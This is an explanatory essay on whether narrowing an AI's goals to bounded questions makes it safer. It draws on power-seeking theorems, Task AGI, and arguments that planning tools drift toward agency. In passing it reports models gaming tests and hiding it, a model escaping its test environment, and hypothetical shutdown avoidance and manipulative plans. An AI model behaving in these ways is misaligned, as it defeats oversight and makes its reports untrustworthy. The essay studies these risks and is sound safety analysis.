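# Reduced-Goal Search Tools: Why Narrowing a Capable AI's Objectives Can Make It Safer, and What It Costs

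## What a reduced-goal search tool is

A reduced-goal search tool is a capable AI system that works on one bounded question and has no open-ended aim. Someone supplies the question, the system searches for an answer and returns it, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for something close to this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI systems escaping human control. Researchers have disagreed since then about how much safer the restriction makes a system and how much less useful.

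Two example problems show the range of work such a tool might do.

Problem A is to find a faster procedure for multiplying small matrices. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly in graphics, engineering and AI. The method students learn needs eight multiplications of single numbers to multiply two grids of two rows and two columns. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A program can extend the saving to a big grid by cutting it into four blocks, treating each block as a single number, and using the same method again to multiply the blocks. For grids of 1,024 rows and columns, that takes 7¹⁰ multiplications instead of 8¹⁰, or roughly 280 million instead of 1.07 billion. A short program can check a proposed procedure by expanding its formulas, comparing them with the definition of the matrix product, and counting the multiplications.

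Problem B is to find a plan that cuts influenza deaths in a city next winter. A candidate plan might combine earlier vaccination in care homes, better ventilation in schools and a phone line for sick people who live alone. No program can test the plan in advance, so the best available score is a forecast from an epidemic model or experienced health officials. The real result is known only after nurses, councillors and residents have carried out the plan. Even then, it is hard to tell whether the plan worked, because a mild strain could have lowered deaths without it.

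### From question to action

The first step is to write the question, which sets the goal and its limits. Problem A's question can be short: find a procedure that multiplies matrices of the given sizes exactly, using fewer multiplications than the best known one. Problem B's question takes more care, because somebody has to decide which deaths count, over which weeks, how much money is available, and what the plan must leave alone.

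A search then proposes candidates. It may be a program that makes small changes to earlier attempts, or a neural network that writes out a whole plan in one pass. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast between a chess program that explicitly searches a tree of possible moves and one that proposes a move at once, using a kind of planning built in by training. They describe both planning and reasoning as optimisation, meaning the search for a high-scoring option among a vast number of possibilities, and add that in practice many plans are good enough. Some searches handle only one kind of problem, while a general-purpose search uses the same machinery for a wide range of them.

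The evaluator scores the candidates the search proposes. It can be a program, a model or a person, and its scores usually go back into the search, which drops the weak candidates and works on the strong ones. Problem A has a nearly ideal evaluator, but its score is still a stand-in for speed, because a procedure with fewer multiplications may run slower on a particular chip. For Problem B, the evaluator can only estimate. The loop ends when it reaches some limit, such as a number of rounds or an hour of computing time. The tool then returns its best candidate, or several candidates with their scores and the reasons for those scores.

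The last part is the person or program that acts on the answer. A programmer copies the new matrix procedure into a software library, or a script installs it with nobody watching. The city's health department adopts the influenza plan, rewrites it or throws it away. This part is outside the AI model, and people easily forget it when they use "the AI" to mean only the model.

Ordinary code usually joins the parts together. Programmers call this code a scaffold, and it can be very simple. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) gives an example for a mathematics problem: one copy of a model writes several solutions, a second checks each of them, and a third combines the results into a clear explanation. A scaffold can also connect a model to web search, files or other programs, which gives the system ways of affecting the world that the model alone did not have.

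### Training, utility and agents

The model at the centre is usually a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that turns an input into an output. Developers define a score, called the training signal, then run the network on examples and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the score. In Aguirre's example of image recognition, the network gives a probability for each possible label, and the adjustments raise the probability of the correct one.

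A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Aguirre thinks this training produces a surprisingly general system, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities. Aguirre therefore considers the label "narrow AI" misleading, though some people have applied it to language models because predicting text is a single task.

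Reinforcement learning trains a system using a reward, a number the system receives for its actions. Training adjusts the weights to raise the total reward the system can expect over time, usually counting later rewards less. Developers of language models commonly add a round of reinforcement learning after training on text prediction, with higher rewards for answers that people rate well.

The training signal and the evaluator are easy to confuse because both are scores. The training signal shapes the model's weights before anyone poses Problem A, while the evaluator ranks candidates as the tool works on Problem A and need not change the weights. A designer can use one score for both purposes. The count of multiplications would then rank the model's attempts and also be used to update its weights.

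Expected utility comes from the theory of choice. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an action is the average over its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is the action, *o* is each possible outcome, P is probability and U is utility. Suppose one influenza plan has a 50% chance of preventing 100 deaths and a 50% chance of preventing none, while another is sure to prevent 40. If utility is the number of deaths prevented, the first plan has an expected utility of 50 and the second has 40, so a system that maximises expected utility picks the first. A cautious health official might well pick the second.

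An agent is a system that chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects from them. The textbook agent maximises expected utility exactly. Bengio and colleagues also count systems that do so only approximately, and they treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on three "pillars". Affordances are what a system can do in the world. Goal-directedness means that the system ranks some outcomes above others, as a chess program ranks winning above losing. Intelligence is knowledge plus the ability to reason with it.

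The middle pillar, having goals, is the hardest to define. On this account, a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another does have a preference. A language model trained only to predict text has no goal either. Later training on human ratings typically gives it some, and a scaffold can give an untuned model a goal by writing one into the input at every step.

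### Four meanings of "narrow"

People call a system narrow for at least four reasons, and a system can be narrow in one way but broad in the others.

A reduced-goal search tool may have a limited goal. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky largely wrote, defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded region of space, a limited time and a limited amount of effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" clearly fails this definition. Filling a cauldron, as Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broomstick to do in Disney's sorcerer's apprentice story, also fails, though less obviously. Suppose the utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock, and 0 if it is not. This goal has a place, a deadline and a top score, but a broomstick that maximises expected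 utility can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras or memory might be faulty. One more bucket always raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick keeps adding water and floods the workshop.

A limited goal therefore has to limit effort as well as outcome. Arbital's suggested fix is a rule that accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, so pouring more after that gains nothing. The wording of Problem A matters for the same reason. "Fewer multiplications than the best known procedure" has a natural stopping point, while "as few multiplications as possible" may keep a search running for as long as computing time remains.

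A system can instead be limited in its skills or knowledge. Developers build such a system by training it on a small body of data for a specific job, or by distilling a small specialist from a general model. Its individual outputs can still surprise people. Aguirre's example is a top chess program, which makes moves that no human could predict but does nothing except play chess.

A system can also have limited affordances, meaning limited permissions to act. Bengio and colleagues compare a very intelligent system with no way to affect anything to a person with locked-in syndrome. Real systems are seldom that limited, since even a model in a sealed computer can influence the operators who read its output. Bengio and colleagues also point out that confining a system to the internet isn't much of a restriction, because the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

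Finally, a system may have a short planning horizon, planning only a few steps or hours ahead. Bengio and colleagues list this as a way to keep a system from forming complex and dangerous plans. A short horizon is enough for a tool that picks tomorrow's clinic locations, but a full answer to Problem B has to cover autumn to spring.

Aguirre counts an auction-bidding bot and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, among the least problematic AI systems. Set beside three other cases, they show how little one kind of narrowness implies about the rest:

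| System | Goal | Skills and knowledge | Permissions to act | Planning horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | Narrow: win this lot below a set price | Narrow | Broad for its size: spends money without approval | Short |
| AlphaGo | Narrow: win this game | Narrow: Go only | Narrow: moves on a board | Long: a whole game |
| Program that ranks posts in a social feed | Broad: more clicks are always better | Narrow | Narrow: the order of posts | Short: the next click |
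| General language model that answers Problem B in text | Narrow: one question | Broad | Narrow: words on a screen | Long: a winter |
| The same model with the city's email and budget accounts | Narrow: one question | Broad | Broad | Long: a winter |

The last two systems have the same goal and model, but the second is far more worrying to switch on. The properties in the columns can also be harder to separate in engineering than on paper. Aguirre warns that pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

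### Tool AI, oracles, Task AGI and sovereigns

The older literature sorts advanced AI by what the system does with its answers. Karnofsky's tool AI, as quoted in the post *Tools versus agents*, works in two steps. It calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a body of data D. It then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and other actions that also score well on P. His agent AI has the same first step, but its second step is "Execute Action A". His everyday example of a tool, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can and does not seek to maximise any utility. Aguirre uses "Tool AI" more loosely, for any AI that stays a controllable instrument of human purposes, including some narrow agents.

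An oracle is a system that only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses oracles in his book *Superintelligence*, and Katja Grace's reading group notes, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), summarise the chapter. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a superhuman oracle within a very narrow field. An oracle could be a tool with no goals, or a full agent whose only available action is to give answers.

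Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. A Task AGI is an AGI that carries out a series of human orders, each limited in scope and effort. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* equates it with what Bostrom calls a genie, a system that executes a command and then waits for the next. Bostrom's sovereign instead acts on its own in the world, pursuing aims that may be very long-range. The matching entry in Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* describes an AI that neither requires nor accepts further direction. Grace remarks that even an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would qualify as a sovereign.

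"Task AGI" and "tool AI" sound alike, and people mix them up. A tool AI, in Karnofsky's sense, only displays its results and leaves any action to a person, while a Task AGI may act autonomously for as long as the order lasts. In a comment beneath Arbital's definition of a task, a reader complains that newcomers hear "task AI" and imagine something without autonomy, when Arbital means an "optionally autonomous satisficing agent".

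The four types of AI would handle Problem B differently. A tool AI shows the health department a ranked list of plans, with the expected deaths under each and the reasoning behind the ranking. An oracle might return one plan without reasons. A Task AGI could order the vaccine, book the halls and write to every resident over 65, then stop in spring. A sovereign with a general concern for the city's health would not need anyone to pose the problem, and would have no particular reason to limit itself to influenza.

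A reduced-goal tool may be a tool AI or an oracle whose question has clear bounds. A Task AGI that runs the clinics itself is not one, even though its goal is just as limited. The boundaries are not firm. Arbital files oracles under Task AGI, while Grace treats them mostly as a kind of tool and summarizes Bostrom as thinking that each type could more or less emulate all the others. An oracle becomes part of a genie if a script repeatedly queries it for the next step, carries out the answer and reports the result back to it.

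## Why a limited goal should make a capable system easier to control

Restricting how a reduced-goal tool connects to the outside world is not enough to keep it safe, because a short script can give an oracle some of the abilities of a genie. Much of the case for such tools therefore concerns what a capable system would gain by collecting resources or getting round the people in charge of it. The argument has four steps.

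1. A system with an open-ended goal gains from instrumental subgoals, which are things useful for almost any aim, such as money, computing power and staying switched on.
2. A bounded task rewards those subgoals less, because the task ends and extra resources then add nothing.
3. A capable system pursues the goal its makers gave it, and no larger one.
4. A capable system that works only on bounded tasks therefore has less reason to gather resources or resist correction.

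Steve Omohundro, Bostrom and Stuart Russell argued informally for the first premise, and Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of it for simplified environments in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). Yudkowsky defends the second in Arbital's entry on Task AGI. But he doubts the third, which often goes unstated, for systems that learn to do hard enough work.

### A route planner with nothing to gain

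Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reaches the conclusion more directly, arguing that a tool has no goal and therefore no subgoals. He started out pessimistic about the alternative, the Singularity Institute's hope of finding a utility function that matched human wishes so well that a superhuman agent could safely maximise it. He put the chance of a terrible outcome above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the theory first, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

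A driver who dislikes the route Google Maps suggests can change a setting and get another. The program has no goal that depends on the driver accepting the first route, so it has no reason to trick anyone into accepting it. Karnofsky grants that somebody could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one can to any behaviour, but no such function produces that behaviour. He calls it a category error to speak of a tool "wanting" something. A tool may still make mistakes without deceiving anyone, such as misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first.

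He thinks this design should carry over to far more capable systems. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as well have listed its top answers with a score for each. Intelligence seems to him to involve listing possible actions and scoring them, and both steps come before acting. If programmers can separate those steps from acting in the code, they can leave out the instruction to act. He says he is not highly confident of this.

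Karnofsky also answered three objections he had heard in conversation:

- An AI that improves its own code might have to become an agent. He replied that programmers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end.
- Scoring options may require new data, and collecting data is a kind of action. His tool treats its existing data as fixed, and if more would help, it displays a suggestion about what to collect and why.
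- People racing for power might build agents anyway. He accepted that they might, but thought the remedy was security against reckless launches, since reckless programmers would be unlikely to slow down for anybody's safety theory.

Google Maps is a weak example for this argument. It displays its answers without acting on them, but it also has no knowledge of psychology, politics or computer security, so it could not manipulate a driver even if it had a reason to. We can't tell from its good record which of those two limits keeps it safe. A general language model that only displays text has the first limit but not the second. Yudkowsky's response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, classed Karnofsky's tool as a planning oracle, and the dangers of planning itself are separate from the question of motive.

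Karnofsky (2016) later wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had once guessed experts were silent about AI risk because they had strong reasons not to worry, and that the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate for one. After getting to know researchers in the field, he decided that no established discipline had really taken up the question, and he went from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. He does not claim in the post that a displayed ranking is as dangerous as an agent, so he withdraws his guess about the experts more clearly than his argument about tools.

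### Orders that come to an end

A Task AGI may act on its own, so its safety cannot come from having no goals. Arbital gives four reasons it might still be easier to build safely than a sovereign, and the influenza problem illustrates them.

The system can ask its user questions before and during the work. If it recognises that the order is ambiguous, it might ask the health department whether a plan may close schools. Its power can also stay limited, because cutting one city's influenza deaths takes far less ability than running the world's affairs. A sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. A Task AGI could do the same, but its designers can choose to prevent it.

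The task also ends when the winter passes and the clinics close. Lastly, the order may be easier to specify than a sovereign's goals. Arbital's example is "cure cancer" without killing the patients or causing other side effects, which is still hard to specify. But a sovereign's designers would have to describe everything that matters, for every situation it might bring about.

Yudkowsky sees a modest benefit in building a Task AGI instead of a sovereign, which he says might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He advises researchers to list the problems of building a sovereign first and then check which of them a Task AGI avoids, because people who start with the easier case may never notice some of the problems. A system that follows orders also creates a continuing temptation for whoever gives them.

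In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry, one participant thinks the restriction adds little safety and has a large drawback, since people must take part in every medium- or long-term decision. A defender thinks there is a more than 50 per cent chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a Task AGI, but allows that nearly all the difficulty may lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify. In that case, a sovereign might be only one per cent harder to build, and choosing the smaller goal would lose most of its benefit.

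### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues tested the first premise, which can sound like a projection of human ambition onto machines. They used a finite Markov decision process, a setting simple enough for proofs. It has a finite list of states and a set of actions that move a system between them, sometimes randomly. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

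A discount rate, γ, sets how much weight a system gives to future rewards. The system multiplies a reward *n* steps ahead by γⁿ, so one with γ near 0 gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step, and one with γ near 1 weights distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

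Here V\* is the most reward a system can collect starting from state *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, and E is an average over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the system cannot control where it starts, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. A state the system can never leave has a power of ½, the average of one such number. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

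The theorems describe what is optimal for most reward functions, where "most" means most of the ways to distribute a given set of rewards among the states. For example, if a system could stay forever in any of four states, one of them "off", then four different rewards can be distributed among them in 24 ways. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so a system that maximises its long-run average reward stays on in the other 18, or three quarters of the cases. The result doesn't assume a survival instinct, because the system tends to stay on simply because three of the four states are "on".

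Turner and colleagues prove a general form of this for systems that maximise average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. If there are at least three resting places, then for any one of them and any starting reward function, most rearrangements of that function make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Shutdown is one resting place. In Pac-Man, a move into a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while other moves keep thousands of outcomes within reach, so for most reward functions an optimal player avoids the ghost. Other results in the paper hold at every discount rate but need a stricter symmetry, in which the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another.

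A slightly larger example shows what a shorter horizon changes. A system can switch off, or it can step into a corridor and then settle in one of three rooms. Each of the five states has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The probability that switching off is the better choice works out as

P(off) = ½ − γ/4

A system that weighs all future steps equally prefers shutdown under 25 per cent of random goals. The share rises to 27.5 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 50 per cent at γ = 0. With a hundred rooms instead of three, it drops to about 1 per cent for the system that weighs all steps equally and stays at 50 per cent for the system with γ = 0. A short horizon removes the lean towards survival but does not create one towards shutdown, because half of all random goals still make a very short-sighted system prefer to stay on.

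With a bounded goal, a system's incentive to stay on can end once its task is done. Suppose the matrix-multiplication tool's goal gives a score of 1 to every future in which its users have received a valid procedure, and 0 to every other future. After delivery, the score is 1 whether the system is on or off, so it has no incentive to stay on. Before delivery, the incentive remains because shutdown could leave the score at 0.

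A bounded question also doesn't limit the resources an agent might use to answer it. Turner and colleagues recall a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in which an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the planet into computers.

A bounded goal also helps more when it is hard for the system to take control. If seizing the computers is difficult and risky, a system with a modest goal has little reason to try, but if it is easy, even a tiny gain in certainty that the goal will be met could justify it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a similar point about AIs whose unintended wants take little to satisfy. Giving such an AI what it wants may be a useful safety measure while it can't yet overpower people, though it may also make the AI try less hard. The risk is still high once AIs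 are vastly more powerful than humanity.

The theorems concern optimal policies, which developers of real systems almost never find. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise but have not proved it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives the theorems a lot of weight, but it also reports Turner's own later warning that reward is not what trained policies optimise. Designers also don't pick reward functions at random. A goal that ends after one answer may belong to the minority of arrangements that do not favour staying on, and the theorems don't show how hard it is to find such a goal and get a network to adopt it.

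The optimal action can even be the one that leads to less power. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔. The second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because gaining power there is a detour for most goals.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the case for power-seeking is. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that the theorems assume a system's goal is a discounted sum of separate rewards over time, and that they make substantial assumptions about the choices the system faces. The paper still defends power as a convergent instrumental goal, using a different formal framework. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further, arguing that neither the informal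 arguments nor the theorems support a claim strong enough to show that power-seeking AI is an existential risk. If he is right, open-ended goals are less dangerous than the first premise suggests, so limiting them removes a smaller risk.

### Does success at long tasks bring wanting?

Training selects for whatever habits produce good scores, so developers can't assume that a system pursues only the goal they intended.

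Nate Soares set out the problem in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). In his behavioural sense of the word, a system "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it steers the game towards checkmate however its opponent moves.

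Soares then argues that anything good at long, difficult tasks in the real world must behave like this. Suppose a system has to carry out the influenza plan, not just write it. The vaccine arrives late, a care home refuses visitors, and the winter's strain is one nobody expected. The system will fail unless it keeps returning to its target after each surprise, and from the outside that behaviour looks like wanting.

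He also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target a system keeps returning to need not be the one its makers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends. Those wants led to descendants until people invented birth control. A system might likewise come out of training with a mix of aims that happened to go along with high scores. By then it would be very good at getting past obstacles, and a person trying to shut it down would be an obstacle to those aims.

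Soares fairly calls his main point vague and almost tautological. If "wanting" means reaching a target despite obstacles, then any system that succeeds at tasks full of obstacles wants something by definition. That alone is compatible with a bounded tool, because the tool's target could be the order it received, and it could drop that target once the order is complete. The problem for a bounded tool is the second claim, that the system's real target is something else and lasts longer.

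In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers cannot make an AI a docile tool just by wanting one, and that more effective training tends to make AIs more driven. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Anthropic found that it sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem, or by altering the tests. Some users reported that it hid the cheating.

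Another example is o1, an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a computer-security exercise to fix a broken test. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the same site, stresses that OpenAI had trained o1 to solve generic puzzles, not to hack.

These episodes are evidence that models sometimes do things their makers don't intend. They are weaker evidence that a model has a lasting goal, since in each case it was pursuing a score within its assigned task. A bounded tool could cheat in the same way and still have no goal that extends past its answer. The cheating would make its answers unreliable, which is a different problem from resistance to shutdown.

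*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes preliminary experiments with simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair problems. More capable models tend to do better at most tasks, though, so this correlation doesn't show that adaptability caused the success. It also doesn't show whether a model keeps one aim from task to task.

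The engineer Eric Drexler takes the opposite side in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He thinks people's intuitions about intelligence come from having known only intelligences that evolved biologically, and that AI is different enough to change what they should expect. This weakens the comparison with humans more than it weakens Soares's argument about obstacles, which would apply to anything that has to complete a long job, whether it evolved or was engineered.

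A critical review beneath Soares's post accepts the link between long tasks and goal-directed behaviour but describes three ways to avoid disaster. An AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when it conflicts with the AI's other goals. Its wants might take an internal form that never makes betrayal look attractive. Or people might keep humans involved, as they would with an oracle, instead of building AIs that carry out long tasks alone. This third option is the reduced-goal proposal. A tool that writes the influenza plan and leaves the city to deal with late deliveries has less need for the persistent behaviour that worries Soares.

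### Limiting what a persistent system can do

A bounded AI could even be allowed to pursue some goals, as long as it lacks the abilities to do much harm in pursuing them. Ability can vary by field, so a system can be excellent at chemistry, poor at persuasion and useless at breaking into computers. The hope is that some combinations of skills are strong enough to bring large benefits but too weak in dangerous areas to cause a catastrophe.

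AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a working example. It has helped biologists greatly and is not going to take over anything on its own. A system for designing drugs could in principle be much more capable than AlphaFold and still contain little information about politics or human psychology. It might act as an agent within its field, trying one molecule after another until one works. But its search would be limited to molecules, and it would lack the skills to outwit anyone trying to turn it off.

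Designers would rarely be sure where the dangerous combinations begin, so the proposal also needs a reliable way to interrupt the system. People must be able to notice bad effects and stop the system before the damage becomes unacceptable, which should be easier when the system is less capable. They must also understand the field well enough to recognise those effects, which excludes some of the most tempting uses. AI safety research as a whole would be too poorly understood to automate this way, though parts of it that people can check might qualify.

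Useful combinations may not exist for the problems people care about most. In medicine, and in software that lives depend on, the useful skills may be hard to separate from the harmful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect, for example, that curing ageing would take an AI dogged, strategic and goal-oriented enough to develop a very deep understanding of biochemistry.

In early 2025, supporters of bounded systems could point to the uneven abilities of language models. Some answered doctoral-level science questions yet played noughts and crosses badly. But nobody designed that unevenness for safety, and better training may remove it. A scaffold can also supply some of the missing abilities.

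### A test that could separate the two views

Success at longer tasks won't settle the dispute. Soares expects systems that succeed at them to want things, and a defender of tools can reply that such a system wants only what its current instructions ask for. Both expect a capable system to work around obstacles while following an order, but they disagree about what happens when the order changes.

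An experimenter could give a system a long task with target X, let it make progress, and then tell it to pursue Y instead, or to stop. X should still be within reach, and the system should have a way to keep pursuing it that appears to go unnoticed. If the system drops X at once, and does so across many pairs of targets, its aims probably come from its instructions. If it keeps steering towards X, or towards something else nobody asked for, the premise that it pursues only the goal its makers gave it is false.

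The case for bounded systems needs another measurement. Researchers could train one group of models only on hard problems in a single field and another on long tasks of every kind, then compare models from the two groups that do equally well in that field. If the specialized models are just as good at persuasion, hacking and evading shutdown, limiting the field has done very little to make them safer.

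Either experiment would need a series of increasingly capable models, because Soares's claim is about a trend. Good behaviour from one weak system would be only weak evidence against the claim, and a strong system might behave well because it had recognised the test.

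## Why a search for plans can be dangerous without an agent

A system that drops every target as soon as its instructions change, and so shows no sign of having its own aims, could still produce a disastrous influenza plan for a city's health department. The department's staff would then carry it out, using all the permissions the tool lacked. Critics of tool AI have argued since 2012 that much of the danger comes from how a search picks one plan out of a huge number of possible ones, and that who carries the plan out matters less.

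### How a general-purpose search finds a plan

The alignment researcher John Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a fairly broad range of problems and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. The definition covers only the input and output, so the search need not work by listing actions and predicting what each would cause, even though an observer judges it by the consequences of its plans.

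A search for plans can break a problem into smaller ones. Wentworth thinks the method many people picture, generating whole plans at random and discarding the bad ones, is usually far too slow and isn't how people plan. Someone planning a trip to the shops first considers only the tightest constraint, perhaps the one free hour in their day, then picks the shop closest to where they will be at that hour. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle works out routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and uses straight-line distance to decide which are worth exploring. A search that accepts any start and end point can run itself on each of these smaller problems, which is one reason Wentworth expects training to favour searches that accept many different goals.

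On Problem B, a search of this kind might first work out an ideal vaccination schedule while ignoring the shortage of nurses, then treat finding nurses as a new problem. In any one environment, the same few constraints, such as limited time and money, apply to most plans, so a good search will repeatedly return to the problem of getting more of these resources. Its output can therefore include plans for gathering resources even if the system has no use for them itself.

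### Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky

Karnofsky had also written his tool as a few lines of code that scored every possible action and reported the best one. Yudkowsky replied that this sketch hid four parts that nobody knew how to build: an understanding of what the user wants, a model of the world, a way to find good plans without checking them all, and a way to explain the chosen plan.

He pointed out that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. His other example was the Rubik's Cube, where a program can count the moves in any proposed solution exactly. Proving that some position needs at least 20 moves still took about 15 years, and finding a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer took about 15 more. On a problem as open as influenza, a tool would at best return a good answer, and which one would depend partly on which plans its algorithm could generate easily. Two tools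 with the same goal could recommend very different plans, so a user who has checked the goal still doesn't know what sort of plan to expect.

Explaining a plan to the user is also harder than it looks. The only justification for a move by Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was a tree of billions of positions. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky objected to fixing this by giving a higher score to plans the user can understand, because the search would then be choosing explanations for their effect on a person.

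In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Scoring the tool on good outcomes instead could favour a falsehood that leads the patient to do what the tool rates as best, and scoring it on the patient's happiness could favour advice to take drugs.

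Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain, and he allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best design. He objected that "just make suggestions" is an English instruction, which is still far from a program. This part of his reply works better against the repaired tool than against Karnofsky's sketch, which scores actions and leaves the report to a separate routine. If that routine always prints the same table of forecast deaths, costs and dates, its wording isn't chosen to influence the reader, but the table still presents whichever plan scored highest.

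### A plan that creates an agent

In *Tools want to become agents*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes one kind of plan that might score very highly. A tool has to find the best plan that its controllers can carry out with their resources, and the tool itself may be the most capable of those resources. Armstrong therefore argues that for almost any goal, the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. The plan could also be less explicit, such as a complicated plan that copies the tool's software into an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and always take its advice.

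For Problem B, such a plan could look to an official like a routine software purchase. Nobody writing a plan in September can know whether the vaccine will arrive late or which care homes will refuse visits. A ranking by forecast deaths would therefore favour a plan that connects the model to the city's bookings, email and budget accounts and lets it revise the schedule every morning.

One reader objected that a tool told to do something finite "and stop" would not create an agent that carries on afterwards, just as Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when a user asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits the search but not the plan. A tool that prints Armstrong's plan and then halts has fully obeyed the instruction.

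Another reader suggested that the change from tool to agent depends on whether a system can model its own workings and possible changes to them. Designers can leave this ability out. A search that cannot represent the tool, its software or its users cannot propose connecting the tool to anything. Armstrong's language of wanting and motivation also goes beyond what his argument supports, since a program can rank an option first without any motive, and people still have to accept the option.

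### Why hard goals leave few safe plans

Armstrong picked out a single plan, but Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, makes a more general argument through a lightly fictionalised conversation with Wentworth. Their example is a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most of the plans fail. Wentworth expects most of those that might succeed to involve instrumental subgoals such as acquiring resources or power, and he expects most ways of acquiring power to conflict with human values. Human values are complicated, and a plan has to respect all of them, whereas "get more resources" is a simple idea that many plans will contain.

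This list of plans contains no agent. Wentworth expects good plans to be far rarer than many people imagine. He thinks they picture asking an oracle for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. If he is right, a researcher who meant to read every plan and reject the unfriendly ones would have to read a great many and judge each one correctly.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, including beating a chess grandmaster, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same form for each goal, but it is plainly wrong about chess, because chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing power. Curing cancer must differ from chess in some way that the dialogue does not specify. Ngo was also asking about the first AI that can do a given task. An extremely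 powerful agent would be dangerous with almost any task, so showing that it would do this one dangerously is little evidence about the first AI that can do it.

Other readers suggested what the difference might be. One proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how much it involves the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis and building a billion-dollar company are both hard, but only the company involves customers, rivals and laws. Garrett Baker argued that chess programs are safe because their designers can describe everything the program can consider and state the goal exactly in those terms. An AI that knew about the outside world might suggest lobotomising the grandmaster before the match. He would trust a planner on harder problems if people could verify that its plans had no disastrous effects. Otherwise, its environment would have to be small enough for people to state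 the goal fully, and the AI would have to be unable to infer that a larger world exists.

Soares attributed part of the difficulty to the size and unpredictability of the world. A complete plan for a biology project would have to specify a response to every possible experimental result, which is more than anyone could write down. An oracle asked for such a plan could report that it found none, or run out of time and memory. It could also recommend running a reasoning system during the project, or request a constant supply of observations and return one unexplained action at a time. Either of the last two leads back to something like an agent, which supports Armstrong's conclusion with a different argument.

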